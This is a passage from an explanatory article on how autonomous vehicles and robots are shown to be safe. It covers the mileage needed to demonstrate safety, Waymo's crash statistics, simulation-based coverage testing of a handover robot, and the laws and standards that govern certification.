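Large improvements are easier to demonstrate. If the true rate is 80 per cent lower, about 580 million miles give the fleet an 87 per cent chance of having at most two deaths, which is few enough to pass. (Kalra and Paddock's formula would give 177 million miles, less than a fleet with no deaths at all would need. It uses an approximation that works only when the expected number of deaths is fairly large.)

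### When the calculation breaks down

Trials are often not independent. Suppose the delivery robot made its 200 passages over ten days, 20 a day, and its sensor works or fails depending on that day's sunlight. All 20 passages on a given day then succeed or fail together, so the engineer has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent. Cars in a fleet run the same software, often on the same streets in the same weather, so a thousand of them may be repeating much the same test.

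Test cars must also meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers they are compared with, because a million miles in Phoenix show almost nothing about driving in snow. Thomas (2016) made the point about conditions in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, after someone on a safety mailing list read a required mileage off Kalra and Paddock's graph.

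Strictly speaking, each software update restarts the mile count, because the earlier miles tested a different version. A fleet that drives five million miles a week needs 55 weeks to reach 275 million, so if its software changes every two months, no version will reach that total. An engineer can carry over some of the earlier evidence by showing that the update didn't affect the relevant behaviour, but that requires analysing the software.

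Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything known about the car before the driving starts. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to the same mailing list, argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' prior confidence.

Suppose an engineer thinks a car design is equally likely to cause almost no deaths or to cause deaths at the same rate as human drivers. If the design matches the human rate, there is a 34 per cent chance of completing 100 million miles without a death. Such a record should therefore raise her confidence that the design is the safe one from 50 to 75 per cent. If proofs and tests had already justified 90 per cent confidence, the same record would raise it to 96 per cent. Verification and test driving can therefore support each other, but the result is only as reliable as the reasons for the starting figure.

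### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo runs driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of all human drivers in the same areas, counting every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
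|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it published its methods in peer-reviewed papers and its data are public, so others can repeat the analysis. Waymo left out motorways, gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes. It couldn't adjust for the time of day.

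An outside analysis found a smaller but still large difference. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data.

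The institute's analysis isn't entirely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage, though the researchers decided for themselves which crashes counted. They couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not miles.

Both analyses combine many versions of the software. This matters less if the rate has been stable, and some evidence suggests it has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, close to the 82 per cent in the latest figures. Waymo's development process therefore seems to have produced safe versions so far, which is a reason to expect the next version to be safe too, although that version would still be untested.

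Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock required a fleet to drive without a death, but it has been involved in at least one fatal crash. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's report on a fatal collision with a motorcycle in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to a Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025), the car was yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcyclist hit it from behind. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove away.

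Even if Waymo's car did nothing wrong, leaving out this death would be unfair to human drivers, whose figure of 1.09 includes deaths that a careful driver couldn't have prevented. But comparing the fleet directly with that figure would be unfair to Waymo. The national figure counts one death against the miles of both cars when two human drivers have a fatal collision, whereas Waymo's record counts a death in a collision with a human driver against only Waymo's miles. Waymo avoids this in its own comparisons by counting crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

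Average American drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths.

Much less driving can expose a bad system. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, the driving system from Ishii's study, in simulation and on a test track. It showed only 6 of 14 driving skills and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At Autoware's rate, a tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crash within 1,000 miles. This is compatible with Ishii's finding that the car follows its planned path closely, because the plan itself can be bad.

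### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Most miles are uneventful, so random driving is a slow way to find faults. In a simulator, engineers can create unusual situations and track which ones they have tried. Chip designers call this coverage-driven verification. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015) applies it to BERT2, a robot that hands objects to a person and has a humanoid torso and two arms.

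The person starts the handover with a voice command. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and signals, and the person gives a second command when ready. The robot then uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking at the object, has a hand near it and is pulling on it. It should let go only if all three are true. The code that controls this has 212 statements.

A test has to include a simulated person who does things at particular times. The researchers created each test in two stages. They first chose a sequence of actions, such as "give the first command, wait, give the second command, look at the object". A program then filled in the details at random within set limits, such as how long to wait and at what angle to hold the head. They chose the sequences in three ways:

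- **Unconstrained:** the program picks actions at random, so the person may ignore the procedure completely.
- **Constrained:** the person always starts the robot properly and then acts at random.
- **Model-based:** a model checker searches a simplified model of the handover for a run that reaches a chosen situation, and the person's part of that run becomes the test.

In the third method, the researchers used a model checker to find a useful example rather than to prove the robot correct. *Coverage-Driven Verification* (2015), an earlier version of the study, also reported that four requirements were true in the model. For the requirement that the robot lets go when all three readings are right, the printed formula means only that this happens in some run, as with Belle's weak plans. One such run is enough to generate a test, but it doesn't prove that the robot always meets the requirement.

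### What coverage measures

The researchers used three measures of coverage. Code coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests ran. Requirement coverage shows which requirements the tests exercised. For example, a test in which the person never appears can't show whether the robot lets go at the right time. The third measure covers combinations of what the person and the robot do, such as the person walking away while the robot times out. Of 33 combinations, 20 should be possible if the code is correct, and the tests eventually reached all 20.

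None of the 100 unconstrained tests or 100 constrained tests led the robot to let go of the object. It would let go only if the simulated person gave both commands at the right times and then got all three readings right, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Four model-based tests were enough to check every requirement on the list.

These are the faults that the tests found:

- The robot's hand moved faster than the limit of 250 mm/s at the start of every handover, and also when picking up the object.
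- In one of the four model-based tests, the robot hit the person while moving faster than the limit.
- In two of the unconstrained tests, the gripper closed with the person's hand within 5 cm of it.

The last fault didn't occur in any constrained or model-based test. In a proper handover, the person's hand isn't near the gripper when it closes, so tests in which the person follows the procedure can't show what happens when it is. The model-based tests covered situations that the engineers had thought of, but this danger appeared during random testing, in a situation they hadn't planned for.

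The earlier study checked the same gripper requirement in 46 unconstrained tests without a failure. By the rule of three, this shows only that the failure rate was probably below about 6.5 per cent. In the later study, the gripper failed 2 of 46 such checks, or 4.3 per cent. At that rate, there is a 13 per cent chance of 46 clean checks in a row. The fault may therefore have been present in the earlier study, although the code also changed slightly between the studies.

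Code with high test coverage can still be wrong, because a statement that runs without a problem in one test may fail when the robot's arm is in another position. The simulated person was only a floating head and hand, so no test could reveal a collision with an elbow. Luckcuck calls the difference between such models and the real world the reality gap.

These tests also don't measure how often the robot will fail in use. Real people don't choose their actions at random, so two dangerous closures in 100 tests could correspond to a much higher or lower rate in a factory. Fleet records can provide an estimate of that rate, but only after the robots are working among people.

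### What laws and standards ask for

Regulators have to decide whether evidence of this kind is good enough. Developers often organise it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that it is safe in this particular building. A narrower supporting claim would be that the robot is never in the doorway while the door is moving. The evidence would include the proof, tests of the robot's speed and measurements of how long the door stays open. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses its crash record to check afterwards that this process works.

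UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to argue in a safety case that their evidence is sufficient. An independent assessor reviews the argument. The standard doesn't set a number of miles or a list of tests to pass. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, due to apply from January 2027, lets manufacturers of most machines assess their own compliance. As adopted in 2023, it removes that option when a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", for example if a learned program decides when to stop a robot arm near a person. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must then examine the design or the manufacturer's quality system. It is debatable whether a network counts as self-evolving if its weights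 no longer change after it is sold.

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot and its installation in a workplace. The robot's manufacturer and the company that installs it do most of the checking themselves. The standard is more specific about particular hazards than a safety case is. Araiza-Illan and colleagues took their speed limit of 250 mm/s from the 2011 edition.

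The United States has no federal driving test that a driverless car must pass before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls. The agency has also required companies to report crashes since 2021, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). States can add their own conditions, and California requires permits.

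Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise a vehicle before anyone can use it as self-driving. Under the Act, these vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Waymo's figures don't show whether its cars meet that standard, because its comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers. The company says nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In 2025, the British government said it aimed to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services before then.

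| Law or standard | Evidence | Who checks | Role of the robot's account of its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation (learned safety functions) | risk assessment, design documents, tests | a notified body | a record for the authorities and information for operators |
| ISO 10218:2025 | inspections, measurements, tests, design reviews | the manufacturer and the installer | none |
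| UL 4600 | a safety case, which may include proofs | an independent assessor | possible evidence, if the developer can show that it is reliable |
| US federal rules | the manufacturer's certification, then crash reports | the manufacturer, then NHTSA | none |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | evidence of safe and lawful driving | the government | no special status |

None of these requires a mathematical proof. A manufacturer can usually include one with the other evidence, but then has to convince the assessor that the model used in the proof matches the machine. Aviation has gone further with DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, which explains how developers can use proofs in place of some tests.

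### Does the robot's own explanation count?

The EU regulation comes closest to giving the robot's reasoning a legal role. As adopted, it requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. Where relevant, such a machine must also tell operators what it is about to do and why. These duties help investigators and people working nearby, but they don't replace the notified body's assessment, and a robot arm that explains its movements still needs a tested way to stop.

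IEEE 7001, a standard published in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. At one level, a user can ask the robot why it has just done something, and at the next, what it would do in a given situation. A designer can choose a high level for investigators and a lower one for passers-by.

A robot can meet a high level of transparency and still be dangerous, because it may accurately explain a bad decision. The explanation must also give the real causes of the robot's behaviour. A BDI agent's stored beliefs and plans can show these causes, but the text that a vision-language-action model writes may not. Luckcuck suggests an "ethical black box" that records a robot's sensor readings and internal state, so that investigators could check its decisions after a failure without relying on the robot's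 own explanation.

In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues proposed a way to decide which evidence a certifier needs. They divide an autonomous system's behaviour into three layers: reactions, rules and principles. The delivery robot's reactions would include braking when something moves in front of it. Its rules might include giving way to people at the door. Its principles would settle conflicts between rules, for example by putting a person's safety ahead of an urgent parcel.

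Certifiers have the most experience with reactions, which they can check with tests and with proofs like those about braking distances. If a robot stores its rules explicitly, an analyst can also verify that its decisions follow them, as Dennis and colleagues did for pilotless aircraft and the Rules of the Air. Principles are the hardest to certify, because people must first agree on what they are and which take priority when a robot can't satisfy them all.
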